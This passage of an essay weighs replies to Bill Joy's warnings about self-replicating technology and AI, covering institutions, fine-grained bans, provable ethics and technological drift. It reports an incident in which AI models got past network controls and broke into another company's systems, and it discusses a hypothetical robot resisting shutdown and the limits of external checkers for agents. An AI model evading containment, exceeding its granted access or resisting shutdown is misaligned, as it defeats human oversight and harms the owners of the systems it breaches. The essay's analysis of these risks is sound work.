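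with both starting at 1. Two centuries are eight periods, which gives 256 times as many people and nine times as much food. World population has in fact grown about sixfold since Malthus's time, and farming has kept pace. Brown and Duguid blamed tunnel vision again. Malthus saw two curves and missed the rise in farm productivity and the move to cities, where families had less need of many children.

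The sixfold figure is weaker evidence against Malthus than Brown and Duguid suggest, since he allowed for a ninefold increase in food. In a passage they quote in a note, he says that "the strong law of necessity" would hold population down to what the food supply could support, so he did not expect it to grow 256-fold. The same note gives better evidence against him. Broadly, poor countries have the largest families and rich ones the smallest, the opposite of what we would expect if scarcity were the main limit on births. People began to have fewer children for social reasons that his model did not include.

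Brown and Duguid also used Malthus to show that an exaggerated threat can do harm. Malthus proposed making the lives of the poor so miserable that they would stop having children, and his reasoning helped justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. The economist Amartya Sen wrote that the Malthusian perspective "has much blood on its hands". Brown and Duguid feared that people who overestimate new technological threats may come to see civil liberties as a luxury. Joy treated the public's attachment to privacy as an obstacle to his plan.

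### Replicators and their surroundings

Brown and Duguid's main answer to Joy is that the number of surviving copies a replicator makes always depends partly on its surroundings, which people can alter. Even a seaweed that was overrunning the Mediterranean floor needed a place with no predators.

People have long limited replicators in this way, often without attacking them directly. They wash their hands, no longer spit in public, regulate burials and report infectious diseases. Much of the campaign against AIDS consisted of changing the behaviour that spreads the virus. Computer users can install protection against a software virus or, if that fails, disconnect the machine.

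The chapter adds two reasons to expect replicators to be fragile. Merkle, who had worked on the simulations of molecular machines, said that artificial replicators function only in carefully controlled artificial environments. New ones would therefore be weak at first and dependent on the people who maintained those conditions. Chain reactions also keep going only within a narrow range, dying out if they are too weak and destroying what they feed on if they are too strong. A virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts, and human survivors can organise against it.

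Merkle's point is a good one about machines built from scratch, but it doesn't apply to engineered germs. A modified virus inherits the adaptability its ancestors evolved, and it lives in human bodies and spreads through human contact, which nobody can switch off. The point about efficient viruses is weaker still, because it only explains which viruses last, and somebody who releases one as a weapon may not care whether it lasts. A virus that spreads for a week before its victims feel ill could also kill most of them without much reducing its chances of spreading.

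Brown and Duguid conceded that the release of a damaging organism from a laboratory would be grave, and that altering an environment has harmful effects. DDT, for example, killed the insects that carry malaria but did long-term damage to other species. They also allowed that society "may well cause a good deal of destruction" with the new technologies, but they denied that the destruction would be total. They thought the gap between present threats and the end of society might be more like the gap between a million and infinity than the gap between one and a million. Their claim could therefore be true even if a technology killed millions of people.

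### Institutions as brakes

The digital enthusiasts Brown and Duguid had in mind disliked institutions for slowing things down, but Brown and Duguid considered this slowness a virtue when speed is part of the problem. They observed that laboratories belong to networks whose members monitor one another, unlike Dr Frankenstein's lonely cell. These networks make a leak less likely and easier to trace. They also spread the knowledge needed for countermeasures, just as the internet carries repairs for computer viruses as well as the viruses themselves.

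Brown and Duguid wanted people to invent "radically new institutions" where old ones fail, and wanted society to put as much energy into them as it puts into technology. They were encouraged by the political scientist Robert Putnam's account of the United States around 1900, when new machines and mass migration had filled badly built cities with people who had few ties to one another. Americans responded within a couple of decades with antitrust laws and many new associations, from the American Red Cross to the civil rights organisation NAACP. The atomic age likewise led to new regulators and protest movements.

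But there are two kinds of slowness here. An institution that takes years to approve a product is a brake, while one that takes years to respond to an accident is not. Suppose that a harm doubles every $d$ days and that an institution needs $T$ days to stop it. By then the harm has grown by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

Suppose a problem doubles in size every three days. By the time society responds, it will have grown to 1,024 times its original size if the response takes 30 days, and 32 times if it takes 15. These figures are invented, but they show how much a delay matters when a problem grows quickly. Americans in 1900 had decades to respond to overcrowding and corrupt city governments because those problems grew much more slowly.

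Networks of laboratories do not always help either. Brown and Duguid thought that competition would discourage leaks because firms guard their secrets, but such firms also have a reason to hide their accidents.

Joy knew that institutions existed, but he believed that replicators would spread too fast for them to control. Brown and Duguid's only direct answer is that replicators will be weak at first and need human help. Joy's conclusion fails if that is right. But if the answer is wrong for even one technology, institutions will have to slow that technology quickly, and neither version of the reply shows that they would. Brown and Duguid did not claim that they would, and said that keeping control would take careful analysis, difficult collective decisions and very hard work.

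### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Brown and Duguid hoped that people would heed Joy's warning and so prevent what he predicted. One of their examples of successful foresight was Y2K, the fear that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years repairing software, and the date passed without a disaster. That could be because the warning worked or because it was exaggerated.

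Some arithmetic shows how little the outcome may reveal. Call a warning sound if the disaster would happen unless people acted. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is sound, as judged beforehand, and $r$ the probability that people then do enough to prevent the disaster. If unsound warnings never come true, the probability that a warning was sound, given that no disaster happened, is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{no disaster}) = \frac{pr}{pr + (1 - p)}$$

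Suppose a warning of disaster seemed to have a 50 percent chance of being sound. If people prevent nine in ten of the disasters they are correctly warned about, the absence of a disaster lowers that chance only to 47 percent. If they prevent one in ten, it lowers the chance to 9 percent.

The more someone trusts society to respond, the less they can learn from the failure of old prophecies. Someone who thinks institutions are useless may reasonably say that all the earlier prophets of doom were wrong, so Joy probably is too. Brown and Duguid thought institutions work rather well, so they can't rely on that record nearly as much. They rightly ended the chapter by saying that society cannot ignore a prophecy merely because earlier ones turned out to be wrong.

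Telling the two kinds of warning apart requires evidence besides the outcome. One kind of evidence is whether people changed what they did because of the warning, and whether the change was big enough to matter. The Y2K repairs are good evidence of a response to the warning because they had no other purpose. Another kind is what happened to people who ignored the warning. If countries that repaired little came through Y2K just as well, the danger was probably smaller than claimed, although they may have been running software that somebody else had repaired. Warnings that failed to change enough behaviour, such as Fleming's about penicillin, are the easiest to judge, because the harm then occurs and shows they were right.

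Malthus does badly on this test, and Brown and Duguid seem to have changed their minds about him. In the chapter, they no longer say that he helped prevent the famine he predicted. They say that he got the future wrong and that his advice hurt the poor. Their example of a prophet who prevents his own prophecy is now Oppenheimer, who warned of nuclear danger after the war. He is a better example because governments set up institutions to limit the danger, though nobody can say how much of that was due to him.

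### Looking for the people behind the machine

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made a similar case about artificial intelligence in *AI Anxiety* (2017). They argued that much of the fear of AI comes from "sociotechnical blindness", the habit of looking at a program while overlooking the people and institutions that give it any effect.

They wrote that a program by itself is only lines of code. A trading program affects the world when people connect it to a stock exchange, maintain the computers and treat its bids as real. They compared Bostrom's scenario of an AI takeover to an exchange where bots keep trading after everyone has stopped wanting money and the companies behind the shares no longer exist.

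They also thought that the word "autonomous" misleads people. Human autonomy is the capacity to choose, and it is why we hold one another responsible. Applied to a computer, the word may mean only that the machine produces some of its own data, takes in data its programmer did not specify, or can move about. A machine that is autonomous in one of these ways may surprise its makers, as the Go program AlphaGo did, without having any will or interests of its own.

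Johnson and Verdicchio criticized Omohundro's example of a chess robot that kills the person who tries to unplug it. They said that he had begun to take a metaphor literally, and they asked who had put the knife in the robot's hand. Somebody would have had to give the robot an arm that could hold a knife, sensors to find the victim, and software to control both, or at least a way to acquire them.

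The question about the knife is useful because it directs attention to decisions that people can still change. The point about autonomy is less useful, because Omohundro's robot does not need free will to resist being unplugged. The dangerous tool also need not be as obvious as a knife. Companies now give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) tools that can serve many purposes, such as a web browser or a command line.

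Johnson and Verdicchio also said that forecasters jump to the end of a long development and ignore the human decisions involved in each step. This is Brown and Duguid's complaint about counting to a million. The argument rules out the idea that AI must take over because of the nature of computation. But it does not answer Kaczynski's account of drift, in which people make every decision themselves and still end up unable to turn the machines off.

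The two authors came close to saying this. They conceded that people may adopt "inadequately bounded AI", that such a system can escape human control, and that turning it off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. They thought this was already a real possibility for some systems in use at the time. Their disagreement was therefore about whom to fear, and they wanted people to worry about those who fund AI, decide when it has been tested enough, and choose whose interests it serves. That is sensible advice about responsibility, but a person can be responsible for a machine without being able to stop it.

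### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the fullest recent version of the reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They used "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but are not a separate species. They called AI a tool that people can and should control, and thought controlling it would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They described what they considered the median outcome and gave no probabilities.

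Much of their case depends on how quickly people take up new technology. They distinguished inventing a new method from making products that use it, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Speaking to the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan described a last and slowest stage in which industries and laws adapt. In *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, O'Reilly recounts that factories gained little from electricity until their owners realised that it could power many small machines in different places, instead of replacing one big steam engine.

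Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey that found 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption was even slower in areas where mistakes are dangerous. They had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

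Safety is a major reason for the delay, and the essay gives an example from medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be slow, though in this case they were not slow enough, because the hospitals discovered the problem only after they had begun using the tool.

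The essay also separates capability, what a system is able to do, from power, what it is in a position to do to the world. Stockfish, for example, plays chess far better than any human but has no power over anything beyond the board. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who fear superintelligence expect a more capable system to become more powerful more or less automatically, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and they put much of their trust in the institutions, incentives and rules that stand between capability and power. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

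Johnson and Verdicchio cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices fell suddenly and automated trading is thought to have played a part. They could rightly point out that people were involved with the trading programs at every stage, but this did not stop the crash. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The case supports the view that society keeps control, since institutions did regain it, but they acted after the damage, and the damage was small enough to allow a second try.

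### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted half of the argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), which discussed whether AI was normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who replied two weeks later, he agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers were abnormal, because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. He thought this could justify extraordinary government action, including bans on releasing some products.

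In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) clarified in reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" to do harm. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect slow effects on jobs, but it doesn't protect against misuse. They said the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

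Like Joy, they saw nothing comparable to uranium that inspectors could guard, but they rejected his conclusion that knowledge should be limited. AI methods are widely known, and they estimated that models anyone can download were only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models and control what researchers publish, and even then it could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train a model.

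Their precedent for resilience is computer security. Programs that automatically find software flaws have for years worked on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. During the change, though, a 15-year-old could for a time bring down major shopping websites. For biology, they proposed intervening after someone has the knowledge, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. This also answers Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

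But they acknowledged that governments are bad at the ordinary work that resilience needs. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they wrote that the US government is not known for its competence at this. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and audits. Brown and Duguid had called for new institutions in 2001, and two of their successors now reported that the existing ones could not be relied on.

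An incident two months later challenged this whole argument. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests in July, the company's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so no customer had adopted it and slow diffusion could not have helped. The models also gained access that nobody had meant to give them, and a capable system might become powerful in this way.

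WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported from the Black Hat conference that the attack was slower than many had assumed, and blamed people for failing to control the agents. Johnson and Verdicchio would surely agree that people were at fault, and OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards. But if people had time to stop the attack and didn't, having time is not enough to keep control.

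### The critics' best reply

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, grants nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, and it doubts that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. This is a strong objection, because a change can be gradual and still escape control. Antibiotic resistance developed gradually, and so would the drift Kaczynski described.

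One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* made the objection concrete and questioned whether a world in which chief executives defer many of their decisions to AI deserves to be called normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those executives are still supervising the AI. That depends on how often the executives overrule it and whether they still know enough to tell when they should.

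In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and those build better ones in turn. He thought people should take this possibility seriously, though he did not believe that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 reporting that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, based on early evidence from two case studies.

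The condition matters because AI companies are trying to cause that discontinuity. The gap between invention and use is still wide, as a columnist observes in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. OpenAI had just released manuscripts claiming to settle 377 open mathematical questions, while his bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a transfer. But a laboratory that uses AI to improve AI can use what it invents without waiting for other institutions to adopt it.

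Recent events in AI are testing Brown and Duguid's hope that warnings lead to action. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, warns that people could lose control of self-improving machines, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives Congress "maybe a year" to act. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, a group that has long regarded loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, lists early responses to the July incident, including questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other laboratories and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. None of these had yet become a binding limit on what a laboratory may build.

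## The reply that better engineering can keep control

Institutions usually respond after a technology is in use, so some of Joy's critics wanted engineers to build the limits in beforehand. They took the dangers Joy described more seriously than Brown and Duguid did. Kurzweil wrote that he often defended Joy in debates when others called the feared technologies impossible. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He disagreed with Joy about how much technology to give up.

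### Narrow bans and the time they buy

Kurzweil doubted that anyone could cancel a field like nanotechnology, because he saw it as the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering, which many groups pursue for different reasons. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain it and terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise. He quoted Kaczynski, who had written that nobody can keep modern medicine and discard the chemistry, physics and computer science behind it. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers are entangled but thought the benefits were worth having.

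Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs while continuing to work in the field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed a guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil also suggested a ban on physical replicators that carry their own copying instructions. In what Merkle called the broadcast architecture, each replicator would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so operators could stop replication by switching off the server.

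Kurzweil did not think such limits would be enough. In a letter to Wired, which the mailing-list post *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) quotes, he said that they would give people "more time" to develop defences. Whether a ban does this depends on what else it delays. Suppose a weapon becomes possible at time $t_A$ and a defence against it is ready at a later time $t_D$. If a ban delays the weapon by $x$ and the defence by $y$, the period without protection lasts

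$$(t_D + y) - (t_A + x) = (t_D - t_A) - (x - y)$$

A ban therefore helps only if it delays the weapon more than the defence. Kurzweil thought a broad ban would do the opposite, because it would close the open laboratories that might find a cure while secret ones carried on. A narrower ban, covering only replicators that carry their own instructions, could delay the weapon while hardly affecting the defence.

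He gave no evidence that underground work would continue "unimpeded". Scientists in hiding lose access to suppliers, colleagues and published results, and a ban might slow them a great deal in a field that needs expensive equipment. His argument is strongest if Joy was right that knowledge alone is enough, because a secret laboratory would then need little else.

Narrow bans also need enforcement. In another letter to Wired, the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that a ban was probably a bad one if its enforcers had to keep what everyone else gave up. Kurzweil accepted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance, so he too was asking people to give up some privacy.

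### Shields and computer viruses

Joy had objected that a shield against replicators might attack the living world it was meant to protect. Kurzweil did not answer this directly, but his proposals avoid much of the problem. The broadcast architecture stops a replicator by withholding its instructions, so the defence does not have to attack anything. For other threats he wanted "technology-specific" immune responses. A defence that only has to recognise one kind of threat is less likely to make mistakes than Drexler's shield, which would have to tell dangerous replicators from every harmless organism on Earth.

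But while a built-in limit can prevent an accident, someone planning an attack will leave it out. Kurzweil therefore needed active defences against attackers, and he cited computer viruses as evidence that these could keep pace. When viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they infected. By 2000 a largely effective "immune system" had developed in response, and he estimated, without giving a source, that the damage was much less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. He expected defences against deadly replicators to be even better. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, he argued, which is partly why people write them and also why the response to them is relaxed.

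The analogy is weak for physical replicators. A software company can write a repair, copy it at almost no cost and send it to millions of machines in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person. A computer's owner can also wipe it and restore the files from a backup. People designed computers and can redesign them to resist the next attack, but they can't redesign human lungs. Kurzweil is probably right that a lethal threat would provoke a more intense response, but that would only shorten the delays in producing and giving a vaccine.

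His comparison of damage with benefits is also the wrong way to assess Joy's worry. A defence can keep average losses very low and still fail once, and Joy feared replicators so dangerous that a single failure would be unacceptable.

Computer security also offers an example of the autoimmune disease that Joy predicted. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The software had deep access to each machine so that it could catch intruders. Technicians could restart the computers and delete the bad file, but there would be no comparable fix for a damaged biosphere.

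Kurzweil's case is therefore stronger for nanomachines than for germs. Engineers who design a machine from scratch can make it depend on a server or, as Drexler recommended, on an ingredient that is rare in nature. Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology. He hoped that nanotechnology would eventually replace the DNA inside cells and make the architecture possible there too, but that would require technology far more advanced than anything the attacker needs.

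### The case for going faster

The philosopher Max More went further than Kurzweil and argued that responsible countries should speed up development. He led the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. His reply to Joy for the institute, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment unworkable and unethical.

More's practical argument was a reply to Joy's hope that people could agree "as a species" to hold back. He answered that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. Governments had not prevented the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If only the conscientious gave up a technology, they would disarm themselves and leave it to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".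 He approved of fine-grained limits but expected reckless developers to ignore even those, so he thought open societies had to stay ahead and use their lead to build defences.

Faster research doesn't necessarily shorten the period without protection, because much of the research that leads to a defence also leads to the weapon. More's policy makes people safer only if it brings the defence forward by more time than it does the weapon. The work he wanted on defences against nanomachines and on decoding and disabling engineered pathogens could meet that condition, but a general race in biotechnology might not. Oddly, he considered genetic engineering an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, although it was the only one of Joy's technologies that already worked on things able to copy themselves.

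More's solution to the danger of AI was for people to merge with it. He said Joy had concentrated on Moravec's future, in which superintelligent machines leave people behind, and had ignored Kurzweil's more plausible one, in which people gradually add computing to their own minds and bodies. If the machines "become part of us", there is no rival species to displace us. This requires AI to improve no faster than people can connect themselves to it, which More did not show.

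More's moral argument was that Joy's policy would stop research that might cure diseases from which billions of people will otherwise die. He also described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity that people have learned to tolerate because it happens one person at a time. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may win an infinite reward. Joy likewise weighed a small sacrifice against the loss of everything, but More thought relinquishment had practically no chance of working and would require an enormous sacrifice.

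This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a halt would do no harm. It has much less force against a ban on a few designs, such as replicators that can live in the wild, because hardly any patients need them for treatment. The deaths that progress might prevent also do not settle the matter by themselves, since a disaster on the scale Joy feared would kill those patients too. More admitted that his disagreement was partly about values. He said that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival inadequate. Many people who share his hopes for medicine would not accept that view.

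### Building the safe kind first

Ten years later the law professor John McGinnis applied the argument about rivals to AI. In *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), he argued that states would not give up a technology with such military value, and that even within one country it would be very hard to stop individuals from doing the research. He concluded that heavy regulation would empower "the worst nations on earth". He wanted the United States to support civilian research into "friendly AI", meaning AI that does not harm people or limit their freedom "through either malevolence or stupidity".

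McGinnis expected friendly AI itself to be a defence. It might help prevent less friendly kinds from emerging, and it could serve as a "fire alarm" for other technologies by tracing their consequences through more data than people can handle. He gave the example of global warming, since hardly anybody saw a risk in machines that used a lot of energy when they first spread. He thought newer technologies would leave less time to notice such mistakes. If AI could trace consequences in this way, it would reduce the ignorance that Merton put first among the causes of unexpected results.

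McGinnis thought people feared uncontrollable machines because they confused human abilities with human nature, and that a machine might gain our abilities without our malice. But Omohundro's chess robot has no malice and still resists being switched off. Removing malevolence is the easy part of McGinnis's definition. "Stupidity" has to cover every other failure, including a very capable machine that pursues the wrong goal.

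The plan also assumes that people can tell a friendly system from an unfriendly one before they depend on it. If they cannot, government funding may speed up the development of the unfriendly systems McGinnis wanted to prevent.

### Bringsjord's two answers to Joy

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued in a 2008 article that Joy's reasoning about robots fails. The future may well be dark, he wrote, but we cannot know it from Joy's argument. He called Kaczynski's passage on drift fallacious, and he objected that Joy and Moravec assumed that a person is ultimately software, which could move from one body to another. He thought people should worry about what some of us may do with robots.

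A demonstration with his laboratory's robot, PERI, illustrated this. *A Lack Intentionality of and Free Will in Robots* (Simon, 2020) describes how PERI either held on to a ball that stood for the Earth or dropped it, depending on its program. The people controlling the robot had made the moral choice. This is true of PERI, but the demonstration covers only robots whose makers write out the robots' actions in advance. The makers of a learning system choose its training and may not know what it will do.

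Bringsjord also doubted that machines would ever match people. In a footnote he argued that if the mind were a kind of computation, a worldwide effort begun in 1950 should have built a machine with human cognitive powers within 50 years. He noted that no machine could yet converse like a sharp toddler. Language models now do so easily, which shows that it is risky to conclude something is impossible because it hasn't happened yet. He said that his case against Joy did not depend on this argument.

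His other answer was a method for building robots that does not depend on machines staying simple-minded. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible. People would choose an ethical code and translate it into a deontic logic, a formal language for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They would add facts about the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan. Software would look for a proof before the robot acted. If the software could not determine whether the action was permissible, the robot would wait while people decided.

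They preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail on the next case, while a proof covers every case its premises describe.

### A worked example

Their example is an intensive-care unit with two robots. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support, and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither robot does so. The hospital is choosing among four codes:

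| Code | What it obliges the robots to do | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | Robot 1 ends life support | No |
| $O$ | Robot 2 gives the drug on time | No |
| $J^*$ | Everything in $J$, and Robot 2 delays the drug | No |
| $O^*$ | Everything in $O$, and Robot 1 keeps life support on | Yes |

Let $T$ mean that Robot 1 ends life support and $D$ that Robot 2 delays the drug. Write $\text{Ought}_1$ and $\text{Ought}_2$ for the duties of the two robots. The proof for $O^*$ runs as follows:

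1. $O^*$ gives $\text{Ought}_1(\neg T)$.
2. $O^*$ contains $O$, which gives $\text{Ought}_2(\neg D)$.
3. The robots do what the code strictly obliges them to do, so $\neg T$ and $\neg D$.
4. The best outcome is defined as $\neg T \wedge \neg D$, so it follows.

Code $O$ fails because it forbids nothing that Robot 1 might do, so the prover can derive no more than $\neg D$. A tester could watch Robot 1 behave well under $O$ for a year and never discover this gap.

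One of three difficulties Bringsjord and colleagues discussed is that people break rules too, and simple deontic logic handles this badly. In a puzzle they took from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a surgeon, Jones, ought to operate, and it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he is going to operate. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell her that. Jones doesn't operate. The first two statements imply that he ought to tell her and the last two that he ought not to, which is a contradiction in this logic. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that relied on this system could prove any action permissible. Other logics avoid the problem, and the three researchers were trying to automate them.

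They were less worried about speed, because they expected a robot to need no more than about four million formulas and thought existing provers could handle that many quickly enough. The last difficulty is more serious, because the method is useless when nobody can write down a code. They advised against putting robots in life-or-death situations of that kind, and said Joy's vision might come true if people did so.

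### Proof and learning systems

The method is hard to apply to learning systems because step 3 of the proof assumes that the robots do what the code obliges them to do. Engineers can arrange this if the code drives the robot. They can give a learning system a written code too, but no proof connects the text to what the system's trained weights will produce. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, raised an early form of this objection in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He argued that an intelligent machine has to learn a model of the world from experience, and that this model is liable to override ethical rules that its makers wrote in logic.

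Engineers can instead put the checker outside the learning system, so that the system proposes actions and the checker blocks any that it can't prove permissible. This works well for a short list of actions with known effects. For example, a checker on a drug pump can enforce a maximum dose even if the software sets a higher one. An external checker works badly for an AI agent with a command line, because the number of possible commands is unlimited and no general method can determine what every program will do. A strict checker would block most useful commands, and its owners would be tempted to relax it.

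Somebody must also connect the symbols to the things they represent. Bringsjord and colleagues sketched a formula for Asimov's rule against harming people that includes a term for "injurious", and a robot that fails to recognise an injury can satisfy the formula while causing one.

More recent proposals for provable safety try to supply what is missing. In 2024 a group that included Russell, Omohundro and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio described "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's plans against both. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines, which was still developing its basic tools in 2025. The world model is the hard part, because a proof that a plan is safe holds only as far as the model is accurate,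 and nobody has a model of human society that could support such a proof.

No such guarantee is known for any of the general-purpose AI models in wide use in 2026. Their developers rely on tests, monitoring and restricted networks, and in July OpenAI's models got past their network restrictions. Proof might be more useful for the ordinary software that surrounds a model. Programmers have proved small operating-system kernels correct, and proving that a program cannot reach the internet is far easier than proving that it would do no harm if it did.

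## The view that technical systems set their own course

A proof that a program cannot reach the internet protects people only while its owner keeps the program offline, and the owner may reconsider when a competitor connects a similar one. Some writers believe people lose control of technology mainly through decisions like this. Even if every machine did exactly what its makers intended, the larger system of machines, firms, experts and rivals could still develop in a direction nobody wanted.

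### Ellul and the rule of efficiency

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the most sweeping version of this view in a 1954 book, translated into English as *The Technological Society*. He wrote about "technique", his term for any method that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient for its purpose. The term covers advertising and accounting as well as machines.

Suppose a factory manager compares two ways of packing boxes and adopts the one that takes less labour. Ellul would say the manager made no choice, because the measurements determined the result and a machine could have read them just as well. He described a person in this position as "a device for recording effects and results". The manager could still ask whether the boxes are worth packing, but Ellul thought people had largely stopped asking such questions. They still talked about happiness, liberty and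 justice, but in his view the words had become too empty to guide a decision. Adopting one efficient method also leads people to adopt more, because techniques depend on one another. A large factory, for example, needs detailed forecasts and planning.

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) stressed in *Autonomous Technology* that, in Ellul's account, people want and decide things at every step, but adapting to technique has corrupted what they want. The Jesuit scholar Walter Ong read Ellul less charitably. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) describes a conference at which Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but complained that Ellul made technology a "Frankenstein's monster".

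A more serious problem is that Ellul's thesis is very hard to test. If a town bans cars from its centre, people appear to have put something above efficiency, but a defender of the thesis could always reply that the town has found a more efficient way to attract shoppers. Because the thesis can explain the town's decision whether or not it bans cars, it gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

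### Drift

Winner's notion of technological drift is more modest. People introduce many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the technologies then interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps (now usually called Skolt Sámi), reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region for fishing trips, and the herders soon replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. They could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to their animals. The tame reindeer went wild, and after that only organised groups on snowmobiles could catch them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run a snowmobile, so they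 sold their animals and gave up herding, and a society of near equals very quickly became a hierarchy.

When the Skolts chose the snowmobile, they did not intend the inequality that followed. A herder who preferred skis could not easily have kept using them, because his neighbours' snowmobiles had helped make the reindeer too wild to herd on skis.

Winner thought democratic politics copes badly with such changes. In the standard American theory, people who share an interest organise to defend it. But they often don't know that a technology threatens their interest until the damage is done, and by then they can only ask for compensation. He called this "barndoor closure".

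Winner thought ignorance explained only some unintended consequences. Anyone could have predicted that cities would get noisier, for example, and limited the noise before it damaged people's health. He wrote that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom included anything to prevent them. People value new technology partly because it turns out to do more than its inventors intended, and they accept the bad surprises along with the good ones.

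If the Skolts had seen what was coming, they might have agreed to limit snowmobiles in the first few winters. But people may not turn back even after they see the outcome, and Winner gave two explanations for this.

### The technological imperative

Winner's first explanation is that a technology works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it. A car is useless without roads, fuel and repair shops. He called this need the technological imperative, and it can go much further than anyone expects. He quotes the historian David Landes, who traced how the textile machines of the industrial revolution needed coal and steam engines. The machines and engines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving all these goods took railways and steamships, which used still more iron and fuel. On a smaller scale, heart transplants created a need for donor hearts, and so a shortage that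 had not existed before.

Once people depend on a technology, supplying what it requires starts to seem like a moral duty. In a country where homes run on electricity, anyone who opposes building enough power stations looks malicious or mad. This is one way the dependence on machines that Kaczynski described can arise.

The imperative is conditional, however. It applies only if people want to go on using electricity, and they can usually satisfy it in more than one way. A society may be unable to give up a need but still be free to change how it meets it. Coal once supplied nearly all of Britain's electricity. Britain could not have given up electricity, but it closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

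### Reverse adaptation

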